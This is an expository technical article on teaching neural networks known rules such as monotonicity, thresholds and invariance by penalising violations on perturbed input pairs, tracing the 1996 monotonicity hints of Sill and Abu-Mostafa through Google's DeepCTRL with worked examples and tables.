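# Training neural networks to obey known rules by penalising violations on perturbed inputs, and when the rules hold

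## Rules about inputs and outputs, and what it means for a network to obey them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, people collect inputs and the answers they want for them, called labels. They then change the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. A bank, for example, might use an applicant's salary, debts and years in the current job as inputs, and whether that applicant later defaulted as the label.

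The bank also knows that, all else being equal, a higher salary should not raise the risk of default, though this appears in no row of its data. A rule is a statement like this one, which relates a network's inputs to its outputs and which people know before training. One way to teach a rule is to run the network on an input and on an altered copy, compare the two outputs, and add a penalty to the loss when they break the rule. Sill and Abu-Mostafa did this for credit-card applicants in *Monotonicity Hints* (1996), and researchers have since done it for image classifiers, disease prediction and drone controllers. How well it works depends on what "obeying the rule" means, which can be several different things.

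### Why fitting the labels is not enough

Training a network on a large amount of good data does not guarantee that it will learn the rule. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) gives an example. Wang and Gupta trained a small network on 19,064 examples to predict whether a law student would pass the bar exam from two numbers, the student's undergraduate grade average and score on the law school entrance test. The network was right on 94.89% of the test cases. But among students with an entrance score of 15, it gave a higher rating to a grade average of 2.7 than to one of 3.5, and among students with a grade average of 2.5, it rated an entrance score of 10 above a score of 15. Wang and Gupta also built a simpler model in which raising either number could never lower a student's rating. It was right on 94.97% of the test cases, so comparing the two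 accuracy figures would not reveal that the first model sometimes gives students lower ratings for better grades.

The reason is that the ordinary training loss, or task loss, is a sum over training examples in which each term compares one output with one label. No term compares the output for a 2.7 student with the output for a 3.5 student. The labels constrain the function fairly well where examples are dense, but where they are sparse it can rise and dip with little effect on the loss. Wang and Gupta suspect that this happened here. They add that clean data could produce the same fault, for example if a large university gave every student a 2.7.

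Sometimes the labels themselves break the rule. In *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, the paper that introduced a rule-training method called DeepCTRL, Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021) give a toy example in which a model learns to score job candidates from past scores that carry age discrimination. The model marks down the most experienced people because they were marked down in the training data, and fitting those labels more closely makes the violation worse. They also make the broader claim that in most settings labelled data are not enough to teach all the rules of a task.

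### Monotonicity, thresholds and invariance

A monotonicity rule requires that the output must not fall (or must not rise) when one chosen input rises and all the others stay fixed. Wang and Gupta's everyday example is an app that recommends a babysitter's pay: more hours should never mean less money. Write z for the chosen input and x for all the rest. An increasing rule then requires

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

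If the function is smooth, this is equivalent to its slope in z never being negative. The rule is non-strict because ≥ allows the output to stay level. A strict rule uses > instead.

A rule that holds "all else equal" constrains what happens when one input changes and the rest stay fixed, so it may not hold on average between groups that also differ in other ways. Suppose a funding agency scores schools, and in each state it must treat poorer schools at least as well as richer ones. State A funds 90% of its poorer schools and 80% of its richer ones; state B funds 20% and 10%. The rule holds in both states. But if nine in ten of the richer schools are in A and nine in ten of the poorer ones are in B, the agency funds 73% of richer schools and 27% of poorer ones overall. This is Simpson's paradox, which Wang and Gupta use to show that a monotonic model need not favour a group on average.

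A threshold rule is coarser than a monotonicity rule and requires only that the output be higher when a given input is above some constant than when it is below. In *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, a blog post on DeepCTRL, Seo and Arik (2022) give the example that blood pressure above 140 is likely to lead to cardiovascular disease. The rule does not compare two readings on the same side of 140. A model whose predicted risk falls as blood pressure rises from 150 to 180 would therefore break a monotonicity rule but can still satisfy this one, provided the predicted risk at 180 is higher than at any reading below 140. Here too, the comparison makes sense only between patients who are otherwise alike. A 75-year-old with a reading of 135 may well be at more risk than a 25-year-old with a reading of 145 without contradicting the rule.

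Invariance rules require the output to stay the same when the input changes in some irrelevant way. For numerical outputs, people usually require only that the output change by no more than some small δ. If a program classifies tweets to airlines as happy or angry, replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" should not change the result. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran this test on five sentiment models, three of them commercial products, and the models failed on between 6.4% and 20.8% of the cases. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports a similar problem in newer systems. Adding minimal context, which in theory carries no information about the target sentence, changed the behaviour of every model in the study.

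### One labelled example cannot show a violation

All of these rules compare two inputs. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, use a bank's loan model to distinguish such rules from those about a single input. Checking the requirement "a person with no income should be denied a loan" takes one run of the model, while checking that a fall in income never turns a refusal into an approval takes two. Computer scientists call the second kind of requirement a hyperproperty, which *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) defines as a property that relates several executions of a system, whereas an ordinary property concerns each execution separately.

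So a single labelled applicant can show that the network was wrong about that applicant, but never that it breaks the salary rule. Comparing two applicants from the data rarely helps, because real people seldom differ only in salary. Even if two did, and the higher-paid one defaulted while the other repaid, the rule could still hold, because it concerns the risk of default, and the applicant with the lower risk can still be the one who defaults.

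The remedy is to make the second input by altering a real one in the way the rule describes, then run both through the same network. The two inputs form a perturbed pair. For a model that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, Christakis and colleagues took a person's record, raised the number of felonies by a random amount between 1 and 10, left everything else unchanged, and checked whether the predicted risk dropped. Across eight models, some neural networks and some decision trees, they checked 52 combinations of model and rule and found violations in 33.

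Ribeiro and colleagues point out that tests on pairs of inputs concern the relationship between the two predictions, so neither input needs a label. This makes pairs easy to produce, and people can add them where labelled examples are scarce.

### The penalty

To turn the check into something a network can learn from, one needs a number that is zero when the pair obeys the rule and grows as the violation grows. For an increasing monotonicity rule, where x′ is the copy with the higher value of the chosen input, the natural choice is the size of the drop:

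v(x, x′) = max(0, f(x) − f(x′)).

A threshold rule uses the same formula, but only for pairs in which x is below the constant and x′ is above it. For all other pairs, v is zero. For an invariance rule, v is the absolute difference between the two outputs, minus any tolerance the rule allows.

Training then minimises

task loss + λ × (expected value of v, or of v², over perturbed pairs).

The added term is the rule penalty, and λ, the penalty weight, is a fixed number chosen before training. "Expected" means the average over the random procedure that generates the pairs; in practice, the computer averages over a finite batch of them. Sill and Abu-Mostafa squared the drop, while Seo and colleagues left it unsquared, and this choice changes what the trained network does.

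### A worked example

Suppose a simple model, the straight line f(x) = wx + b, is trained on data that contradict the rule. The rule requires a slope of at least 0, but the training points lie on a line with a slope of −1. The inputs have a variance of 1, so with b at its best value, the mean squared error is (w + 1)², which is zero at w = −1. Each perturbed pair is x and x + 1, so the output changes by exactly w across every pair. When w is negative, this is a drop of −w.

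With a squared penalty, and w below zero, training minimises (w + 1)² + λw². Setting the derivative 2(w + 1) + 2λw to zero gives

w = −1/(1 + λ).

With a linear penalty, training minimises (w + 1)² − λw over negative values of the slope w. The derivative, 2(w + 1) − λ, is zero at w = λ/2 − 1, so the slope rises to zero as λ increases to 2. For larger λ the slope stays at zero, because a positive slope would raise the task loss without reducing the penalty, which is already zero.

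| λ | Slope, squared penalty | Task loss | Pairs that break the rule | Slope, linear penalty | Task loss | Pairs that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 100% | −1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 100% | −0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 9 | −0.1 | 0.81 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 99 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

At λ = 9 the squared penalty has reduced the slope by nine tenths but removed no violations. Its gradient is 2λ times the size of the drop, so it shrinks as the drop shrinks, while the opposing gradient from the data stays close to 2. The two balance just short of zero, whatever the weight. A linear penalty has a constant gradient of size λ until the drop reaches zero, so it removes the drop entirely once λ reaches 2.

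Zhou and Lange (2012), in *Path Following in the Exact Penalty Method of Convex Programming*, give the general result for convex problems, roughly those with a bowl-shaped loss. Squared penalties reach the rule-abiding solution only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, but linear penalties reach it at any finite weight above the Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which relaxing the rule slightly would reduce the task loss. In the example that rate is 2.

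Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but something similar happens. In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify handwritten digits while also requiring it to reconstruct each image to within a set error. This requirement applies to single inputs, but the penalty works in the same way. Squared penalties tended to leave tiny violations on all the data points. Linear penalties brought the violation to exactly zero for a large share of them, but even with a weight that grew during training, no setting satisfied the requirement on more than about 84% of the training images or 75% of the test images. The clean jump to zero in the table is a property of a one-parameter problem. In a real network, a linear penalty should help, but it is still necessary to count the remaining violations.

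### Size, frequency and cost

The size and frequency of violations are separate quantities, and one is a poor guide to the other. With a slope of −0.1, the mean squared drop is 0.01 and the violation rate, the share of tested pairs that break the rule, is 100%. A network that obeys the rule on 99 pairs in 100 and drops by a full unit on the last has the same mean squared drop, but a violation rate of 1%. Which network is worse depends on the use. A bank that rounds its risk scores may never notice the first network's violations, but the second network's will eventually lead it to refuse an applicant because of a raise.

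Obeying a rule increases task loss when the data conflict with the rule. In the example the increase is 1 unit, and a better penalty cannot reduce it, because w = 0 is the best slope that the rule permits. If the data had favoured a slope of +1, there would have been no increase. Most practical cases are probably closer to this second case, because people tend to impose rules that are roughly true. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much AUC fell on five public credit datasets when monotonicity was built into models made of many decision trees. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The reduction ranged from essentially nothing to about 2.9%. It was typically under 0.2% on large datasets, and highest on small ones with many constrained inputs.

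A rule can even improve predictions on new data. Sill and Abu-Mostafa argue that when examples are few and noisy, the gain from a less flexible model may outweigh the harm from a rule that is only approximately right. When the rule is meant to correct a bias in the labels, as with the job candidates, any drop in measured accuracy comes partly from the network reproducing less of that bias.

Choosing λ is difficult. In the worked example, algebra gave the value 2, and data that favoured a slope of −5 would have required 10 with the linear penalty. For a network, nobody knows the required value beforehand. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object on these grounds to fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, because the weight sets how accuracy trades off against obedience but does not specify the level of obedience that results. They mainly criticise a cruder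 practice, in which the penalty rewards the network for going further than the rule requires. In the worked example, this would mean keeping the term −λw when w is positive, and λ = 4 would then push the slope up to +1, at a task loss of 4. They exempt classical penalties that stop at zero violation, but the complaint about choosing the weight by trial and error applies to those too, at least when the weight stays fixed.

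### Obeying a rule by ignoring the input

At w = 0 the line is flat. The model obeys the rule by giving the same output for every x, which makes it useless for prediction. A constant function obeys every non-strict monotonicity rule, for every input and in either direction, and every invariance rule. It also incurs no penalty under the threshold formula above. Requiring strict monotonicity hardly helps, because a slope of one in a million would satisfy it.

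A high rate of obedience therefore means little without the network's accuracy. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) compares trained networks by multiplying prediction accuracy by two measures of obedience. On a task with ten digits, a constant network would score 100% on both obedience measures but about 10% on accuracy, so the product would be only about 10%.

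### Three grades of "the rule holds"

For a straight line, the slope w is enough to tell whether the rule holds. A network's slope changes with the input, and people who say that a network obeys a rule may mean any of three things.

The weakest sense in which a network can obey a rule is that it obeys on sampled inputs. To check this, one draws random pairs of inputs, or takes test examples, and counts violations. DeepCTRL's "verification ratio" is the share of tested samples that satisfy the rule. Despite the name, it doesn't prove that the rule holds on other inputs. Sampling can still bound the violation rate statistically. If 1,000 independent random pairs show no violation, the rate among pairs drawn the same way is very likely below about 0.3%. This bound is useful when future inputs resemble the sample, but there may still be a small region where the rule fails badly, which someone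 looking for violations could find.

In adversarial search, an optimiser starts from an input and changes it step by step in whatever direction makes the violation larger. This can find far more violations than random sampling. Flinkow and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier, 99.30% accurate and trained without any rule, and tested an invariance rule: changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, should change no output by more than 0.05. The rule held for 85.64% of the test images under random changes, but for only 0.49% under changes chosen by an optimiser. A search that finds no violation still doesn't prove that none exists, since a better optimiser or starting point might have found one.

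Only formal verification removes that doubt. A solver, a program that reasons about the network's weights instead of trying inputs one at a time, proves that no pair of inputs in a stated region breaks the rule. Training with a penalty does not supply such a proof. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) criticises penalty methods for this, and Flinkow and colleagues concede that loss-based training offers almost no formal guarantees. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) combines penalty training with verification by training with a penalty, attempting the proof, and raising λ and training again if the attempt fails.

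Proving that a network obeys a rule takes a lot of computation. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) classes checking monotonicity as co-NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common type that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Loosely, anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the pair of inputs that breaks the rule, but no known method can efficiently prove, for every such network, that no such pair exists. A proof also covers only the specified region of inputs. If it covers salaries up to $200,000, the rule may still fail for an applicant who earns $250,000.

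## Monotonicity hints for credit and medical data, 1996

The squared penalty on pairs is a few years older than its first practical use. In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1992) described a general way to train a network on hints, which are facts about a function that its labelled examples may not contain. Each hint needs a procedure for generating examples of it and a measure of how far the network violates the hint on each example. For a monotonicity rule, the example is a perturbed pair and the measure is the squared drop in output. Abu-Mostafa did not think this was better than building a rule into the network's structure, and offered it for cases where nobody can do that.

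In a *Scientific American* article, Abu-Mostafa (1995) explained the idea with two credit-card applicants who are identical except for salary. The applicants can be invented, because training checks only whether the network's two outputs are consistent. He called such inputs virtual examples. A year later, Sill and Abu-Mostafa applied the method to real credit and medical records, in what they describe as the first practical applications of monotonicity hints.

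### Making the pairs

The recipe has four steps:

1. Fit a joint Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions, to the training inputs and draw an artificial applicant x from it.
2. Pick one of the features that the rule covers, each with equal chance.
3. Draw a random shift, for example between 0 and 1, and move the feature by that amount in the direction that should raise the output. The result is x′.
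4. Run both through the network and charge the square of the drop, if there is one.

If the network predicts the probability of default, its output should rise as salary falls. To test this, the method copies an applicant and lowers the copy's salary. If the network predicts a risk of 0.30 for the original and 0.25 for the copy, the penalty is the squared difference, 0.05², or 0.0025. The network's monotonicity error, E, is the average penalty over random applicants, features and shifts.

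Drawing from a joint Gaussian preserves the correlations between features. If well-paid applicants in the data tend to have large assets, the artificial ones do too. The Gaussian preserves little else about the data, and it may produce impossible examples, such as applicants with negative debts.

### The penalty as a prior

Sill and Abu-Mostafa derived their training objective from Bayes' theorem. They started from the belief that the best approximation a given network can make to the true function is "probably approximately monotonic", and expressed it as a prior, a probability assigned to each candidate function before anyone looks at the labels:

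P(function) ∝ e^(−λE).

A perfectly monotonic function has E = 0 and gets the highest prior probability. The probability falls exponentially as E grows, and λ sets how fast. By Bayes' theorem, the most probable function given the data is the one that maximises

log P(data | function) − λE.

For a yes-or-no label c, where y is the network's probability of "yes", the first term is the sum over training cases of c log y + (1 − c) log(1 − y). This is the usual task loss for classification with its sign reversed. For a numerical label t with Gaussian noise of constant size, the first term is minus the sum of (y − t)², up to constants. In both cases, finding the most probable function means minimising task loss plus λE.

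They set λ to 5000, a somewhat arbitrary value by their own description, to penalise violations heavily, and did not try to optimise it. The value is less extreme than it looks, because E is an average of squared fractions. A credit network trained without hints had a monotonicity error of 0.005115, which gives a penalty of about 26. For comparison, assigning a 50% risk to each of the 550 training applicants would give a task loss of about 381. Still, a function with a penalty of 26 is e²⁶ (roughly a hundred billion) times less probable under the prior than a perfectly monotonic one.

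The derivation also implies that the prior should matter less as data accumulate. The task loss is a sum over cases, so ten times as many applicants would make it about ten times larger, while λE would stay the same size. Training on the average loss instead, as is common now, requires dividing λ by the number of cases to get the same balance, so with 550 cases a λ of 5000 becomes about 9.

Bayes' theorem justifies the form of the objective but does not determine λ. A Bayesian would choose λ to match an actual degree of belief, which "a high value" describes only loosely.

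### Two small, noisy datasets

The credit data came from a public repository and covered 690 applicants. Sill and Abu-Mostafa used only the 6 continuous features out of 15 and dropped 24 incomplete records, leaving 666. They describe the label as showing whether the applicant eventually defaulted. In the repository's record, *Credit Approval*, Quinlan (1987) says that the file concerns credit card applications and gives the label only as + or −. The label may therefore be the lender's decision rather than the applicant's later conduct. Similar rules would be plausible for either, but a network trained on lenders' decisions would predict those decisions rather than repayment.

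The medical data gave five blood test results and the number of drinks per day for each of 345 men, and the task was to predict the drinks from the tests. Sill and Abu-Mostafa reasoned that for each test, an abnormal result, whether high or low, points to heavier drinking. By predicting drinks, they avoided a common mistake with this dataset. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that many researchers have used another column as a diagnosis of liver disease, when it only marks which records were for training and which for testing.

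The researchers randomly split each dataset 200 times and averaged the results. Each split had 550 training and 116 test cases for the credit data, and 270 training and 75 test cases for the liver data. They compared four methods: a linear model, a small network with one hidden layer, the same network with early stopping, and the same network with hints. Early stopping means setting aside some training cases and keeping the weights that gave the lowest error on those cases. For the hints, they generated 500 pairs per feature, or 3,000 in all for the credit data and 2,500 for the liver data. They checked how well the rule was obeyed on another 100 pairs per feature not used in training.

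| Method | Credit: training error | Credit: test error | Credit: monotonicity error | Liver: training error | Liver: test error | Liver: monotonicity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 22.7% | 23.7% ± 0.2% | – | 0.802 | 0.873 ± 0.013 | – |
| Network | 15.2% | 24.6% ± 0.3% | 0.005115 | 0.640 | 0.920 ± 0.014 | 0.004967 |
| Network, early stopping | 18.8% | 23.4% ± 0.3% | – | 0.758 | 0.871 ± 0.013 | – |
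| Network, hints | 18.7% | 21.8% ± 0.2% | 0.000020 | 0.758 | 0.830 ± 0.013 | 0.000002 |

The credit errors are the share of applicants misclassified. The liver errors are mean squared errors, scaled so that predicting the average number of drinks for everyone gives an error of 1.0, so the best network explained only 17% of the variation between men.

Hints gave the lowest test error on both tasks. The gains are modest. Compared with early stopping, hints classified about two more applicants correctly in each test set of 116. Sill and Abu-Mostafa call the improvement clearly statistically significant, which probably slightly overstates it, because all 200 splits reuse the same 666 people. The ± figures mostly reflect how the data were split, and a new sample of applicants could shift the results by more.

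### Why accuracy rose

The plain credit network had far lower error than the linear model on its training cases but higher error on new ones. It was overfitting, meaning that it fit accidental patterns in the training sample. Sill and Abu-Mostafa plotted the network's test error and monotonicity error over 5,000 training steps, and the two rose together.

One would expect this if many of the violations came from noise. Suppose a well-paid applicant defaulted through bad luck. To fit that case closely, the network has to raise its predicted risk around that salary, which can easily put it above the predicted risk for similar people who earn less. The penalty discourages such bumps but still allows curves that follow the rule, which a linear model cannot fit.

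A monotonicity rule does not always remove much freedom, however. The thesis *Monotonicity and connectedness in learning systems* (Sill, 1998) and an earlier chapter, *Monotonicity* (Sill and Abu-Mostafa, 1997), both conclude that the flexibility of monotonic functions depends heavily on how the inputs are distributed. Ten applicants who differ only in salary can be labelled safe or risky in 1,024 ways, only 11 of which respect the salary rule. If a second rule requires risk to rise with debt, and everyone who earns more also owes more, then no applicant is better placed than another on both counts, so the two rules together forbid none of the 1,024 labellings. With six independent features, only about one in 32 random pairs of applicants is ordered the same way on all six.

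The training errors suggest that the gains came from the rule itself rather than from restraining the network in general. On both tasks, the networks with hints had almost the same training error as those with early stopping, yet did better on new cases. But the comparison was not quite even, because early stopping set aside 100 of the 550 credit cases and 70 of the 270 liver cases, while the networks with hints trained on all of them. Sill and Abu-Mostafa also did not try weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

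The 1996 paper reports no test of a false rule on the credit or liver data, though one would have been a useful control. Abu-Mostafa had described such a test in 1995, in earlier currency-trading experiments. His group trained networks on a symmetry hint: a price pattern that predicts a rise in the dollar should predict a rise in another currency when it appears in that currency's own history. The hint raised profits in all four markets. Random information in place of the hint had no effect, and a deliberately false hint quickly worsened performance.

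Later work supports the explanation. In *Monotonic Networks*, Sill built a network that is monotonic by design and needs no penalty. He tested it on predicting credit ratings from ten financial ratios, with data on 196 corporate bonds. Its test error was between 3.43 and 3.71 depending on its size, compared with 3.77 to 3.86 for ordinary networks with early stopping and 4.09 for a linear model. Some of its advantage over the ordinary networks may be because it began training near the linear solution, while they began from small random weights. *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2012) reports a similar benefit for Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another as a graph, particularly when the training set is extremely small.

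### Directions taken from the data

The owners of the credit data had disguised the features, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa could not use a column's meaning to decide whether risk should rise or fall with it. They assumed that the columns were things like salary, debt and years in the current job, and that each one affected the risk in a single direction. To find the directions, they trained a linear model on the training data for 300 steps and used the signs of its weights. They did the same for the blood tests.

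These experiments used less prior knowledge than the salary example suggests. The researchers assumed that each feature affects the output in one direction throughout, but they took that direction from the same labels used to train the network. If a feature had only a weak effect, its estimated sign could even differ between random splits, and a wrong sign would penalise the correct function.

Magdon-Ismail and Sill (2008) later examined when this shortcut works in *A Linear Fit Gets the Correct Monotonicity Directions*. They proved that if the true function is monotonic in every input, and the inputs are independent of one another or jointly Gaussian, the best linear fit has the right signs. A fit to a sample will also have the right signs, given enough data. The signs can be wrong when the inputs are dependent in other ways.

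*On Stein's lemma, dependent covariates and functional monotonicity in multi-dimensional modeling* (Zhang, Li and Meng, 2008) gives an example in which the best linear fit to a monotonic function has a slope with the wrong sign. The function, e^(−x₁) − x₂, decreases in both inputs, and the inputs form two clusters centred at (3, 1) and (−3, −1). Calculating the best linear fit from the paper's formulas gives slopes of about −7.5 in x₁ and +2.0 in x₂, although the true slope in x₂ is −1 everywhere. The exponential is very steep in the lower cluster, which makes the fitted x₁ slope so negative that it overstates the difference between the clusters. The positive x₂ slope partly corrects for this.

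Financial data are rarely Gaussian, so the theorem does not guarantee that the six credit directions were right. The lower test error suggests that most were, or at least that any mistakes did little harm.

### What the monotonicity error measured

On pairs that the networks had not trained on, hints cut the monotonicity error by a factor of about 250 for the credit data and about 2,500 for the liver data. Using new pairs was important because a test on the training points alone can miss violations. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes a run in which the penalty on a fixed set of training points fell to zero while violations persisted elsewhere.

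But the new pairs were generated in the same way as the old ones, with the same kind of Gaussian and the same kind of shift. Abu-Mostafa had noted in 1992 that the measured error on a hint depends on how the examples are picked. Sill and Abu-Mostafa did not take real applicants from the test set, change their salaries and compare the outputs, and they did not search for violations. Their figures show that monotonicity nearly held, on average, for artificial people like those in training. Later researchers directly studied how much the source of the pairs matters.

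The same limitation appears in newer work. Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu (2025), in *Generative Hints*, applied the idea to image classifiers, with rules such as "a small rotation should not change the answer". Random noise looks nothing like a photograph, so they trained an image generator and enforced the rules on its pictures. Accuracy on four sets of real photographs rose slightly. The average penalty fell from 0.18–0.77 to below 0.001, but they measured it on pictures from the same generator.

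Sill and Abu-Mostafa also reported only the average squared drop, not the violation rate. A credit figure of 0.000020 could mean that the output drops by 0.0045 on every pair, or by 0.1 on only one pair in 500. Something closer to the first pattern seems likelier with a squared penalty, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it.

Sill's thesis recommends the penalty where strict monotonicity may not hold, and *Monotonic Networks* adds that it can require a lot of computation. In the credit experiment, for example, 3,000 pairs add 6,000 inputs to run through the network at each step, compared with 550 real applicants. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) classes the penalty among "soft" methods, which do not guarantee monotonicity but keep most of a network's flexibility. Researchers still use the same form of objective, for example in *DIM* (2025).

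## How DeepCTRL turns a rule into a penalty on perturbed inputs

Sill and Abu-Mostafa set λ to 5000 before training and left it there. Seo and colleagues, who built DeepCTRL at Google in 2021, saw three problems with this approach. First, people must choose λ before training, so finding a good value means training many networks. Second, they cannot change λ afterwards, even if the network is later used on data where the rule is weaker or stronger. For example, higher blood pressure raises the risk of heart disease more in older patients than in younger ones, so a clinic with many older patients may want the rule to count for more. Third, the rule penalty must be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly as the network's weights change, and many useful rules do not give a penalty like that.

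DeepCTRL uses pairs of original and perturbed inputs to compute a differentiable penalty for breaking the rule. Its network has separate parts for the data and the rule, so people can change the rule's influence after training.

### From a Boolean condition to a gradient

Training uses the gradient to adjust the network's weights. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If the rule "risk is higher when blood pressure is above 140" is scored as 1 when the network obeys it and 0 when it does not, a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the score. The score's gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the network learns nothing from it.

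The DeepCTRL penalty starts from an altered copy of the input, x_p = x + δx. For the rule that the output should be higher when feature k is above a constant a, it is

L_rule = ReLU(ŷ − ŷ_p) · I(x_k < a) · I(x_p,k > a).

Here ŷ and ŷ_p are the network's outputs for the original and the copy, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and I equals 1 when the condition in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

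The two indicators jump between 0 and 1, but they depend only on the inputs, which training does not change. For each pair drawn, they are therefore constants that keep or discard the pair. The weights affect only ŷ and ŷ_p, which change smoothly. If the network breaks the rule on a pair that is kept, a training step lowers the output for the original relative to the output for the copy.

The penalty must still be differentiable with respect to the weights, and pairing each input with a perturbed copy is a way to meet that requirement. This works less well when the rule's condition depends on the network's own output, as in "if the model rates an applicant as risky, then…". The indicator for that condition would then jump as the weights changed, and its gradient would not help training.

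A monotonicity rule needs no indicators, so the penalty is just ReLU(ŷ − ŷ_p) when the output should rise with the input and δx is positive. Weekly shop sales should fall when the price rises, so the penalty there is ReLU(ŷ_p − ŷ). This version is essentially the 1996 hint penalty without the square, though Seo and colleagues call their perturbation method novel and do not cite the earlier work. One difference is that their pairs start from actual training records, while Sill and Abu-Mostafa drew artificial people from a Gaussian.

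In the sales task, the penalty also changed the rule slightly. The original rule was that price and sales should be negatively correlated over time. Computing that correlation at every training step would have taken a lot of computation, so the penalty compared each record with a copy at a higher price. One requirement can hold without the other. If a shop charges more in holiday weeks, when it also sells more, prices and sales can rise together even though a higher price would reduce sales in any given week.

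The size of the perturbation is δx = γ|x|, where γ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. A $5.00 item gets a copy priced between $5.00 and $5.50.

### A worked example with a threshold of 129.5

Seo and colleagues fitted a decision tree to records of heart patients and found that more than 70% of those with a systolic blood pressure above 129.5 had cardiovascular disease. They used this threshold to group the patients, and trained their network with the monotonicity penalty. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone used 129.5 in the threshold penalty instead.

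A patient with reading x gets a copy with reading x(1 + γ). The pair counts only if x is below 129.5 and the copy's reading is above it, which requires γ > 129.5/x − 1. Since γ is uniform between 0 and 0.1, the pair counts with probability 11 − 1295/x for readings between about 117.7 and 129.5, and with probability zero for all others.

| Reading | Smallest γ that crosses 129.5 | Probability that the pair counts |
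|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.177 | 0 |
| 117 | 0.107 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.079 | 0.21 |
| 125 | 0.036 | 0.64 |
| 129 | 0.004 | 0.96 |
| 135 | already above | 0 |

For the patient with a reading of 125, a γ of 0.05 gives the copy a reading of 131.25. If the network predicts a risk of 0.46 for the patient and 0.43 for the copy, the penalty is 0.03. If γ is 0.02, the copy has a reading of 127.5, and the penalty is zero whatever the network predicts.

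The penalty therefore enforces the rule only near the threshold. No original reading below 117.7 counts, and no copy has a reading above about 142.5, which is 10% more than 129.5. The network could give a higher risk to a reading of 110 than to one of 150 without being penalised, although this breaks the rule. If a clinic rounds its readings to the nearest ten, only patients with a reading of 120 can contribute to the penalty.

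The monotonicity penalty has no such gap. If the output never falls when blood pressure rises by up to 10%, it cannot be lower at 150 than at 110, because steps of at most 10% lead from 110 to 121, 133, 146 and then 150. This reasoning doesn't work for a threshold rule, which allows any ordering of the outputs for two readings on the same side of the threshold.

The size of the perturbation also depends on the units. Before training, people often rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the mean blood pressure were 127 and the standard deviation 17, the threshold of 129.5 would become 0.147, and γ|x| would be up to 10% of the reading's distance from the mean. Only readings between about 129.3 and 129.5 could then cross the threshold. Altering the reading in its original units and rescaling it afterwards avoids this problem.

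### Two encoders and a rule strength

DeepCTRL sends each input through two small networks: a data encoder, which produces a list of numbers z_d, and a rule encoder, which produces another list, z_r. It multiplies z_r by the rule strength α and z_d by 1 − α, then joins the two lists end to end. A third network, the decision block, turns the joined list into the output. During training, the same α also sets the balance between the two losses:

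L = α · L_rule + ρ(1 − α) · L_task,

where ρ is a scale factor. When α is close to 1, the output comes almost entirely from the rule encoder and the loss is almost entirely the rule penalty. When α is close to 0, the data encoder and the labels dominate. In the heart and sales networks the two encoders have identical layers, so only this coupling gives them different jobs.

The heart network is simple enough to write out. Each encoder turns 19 input numbers into 16, and the decision block is a single unit that takes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability. It follows that

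log-odds of disease = α · r(x) + (1 − α) · d(x) + b,

where r is a score computed from the rule encoder, d is a score computed from the data encoder, and b is a constant. Log-odds are another scale for probability, on which 0 means 50%. In this case, then, DeepCTRL amounts to a weighted average of the scores of two networks.

Suppose that raising one patient's blood pressure lowers d by 0.4 and raises r by 0.6. The log-odds change by 0.6α − 0.4(1 − α), or α − 0.4. The network breaks the rule on this pair when α is below 0.4 and obeys it otherwise. α can also exceed 1, in which case the network subtracts some of the data score. When Seo and colleagues tried this, the error on one set of heart patients kept falling until α reached 1.4. The pendulum and sales networks have larger decision blocks, so their outputs do not follow this average.

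### Drawing α and balancing the losses

For each batch of 32 training examples, DeepCTRL draws a new α from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which strongly favours values near 0 and 1. About 64% of draws fall within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and only about 19% fall between 0.1 and 0.9. This is meant to train the two extremes well, so that values in between give sensible mixtures.

Middle values of α are rarer, but the rule encoder can learn from the labels to predict disease only when α is between 0 and 1. When α is exactly 1, the labels have no influence, and a network that gave everyone the same risk would have a penalty of zero. When α is exactly 0, the labels count fully, but the rule encoder's output is multiplied by zero, so they cannot change that encoder. In the heart network, the labels' effect on the rule encoder is roughly proportional to α(1 − α), which is zero at both ends.

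The scale factor ρ is needed because the two losses may differ greatly in size. It is the rule penalty divided by the task loss, both measured on the training set before training starts, so the two terms begin equal at α = 0.5. Dividing the whole objective by ρ(1 − α) gives the familiar form, task loss plus λ times rule penalty, with

λ = α / (ρ(1 − α)).

Moving α from 0 towards 1 therefore covers every λ from 0 to infinity. If the task loss starts at 0.7 and the penalty at 0.007, ρ is 0.01. An α of 0.5 then corresponds to a λ of 100, and an α of 0.9 to a λ of 900.

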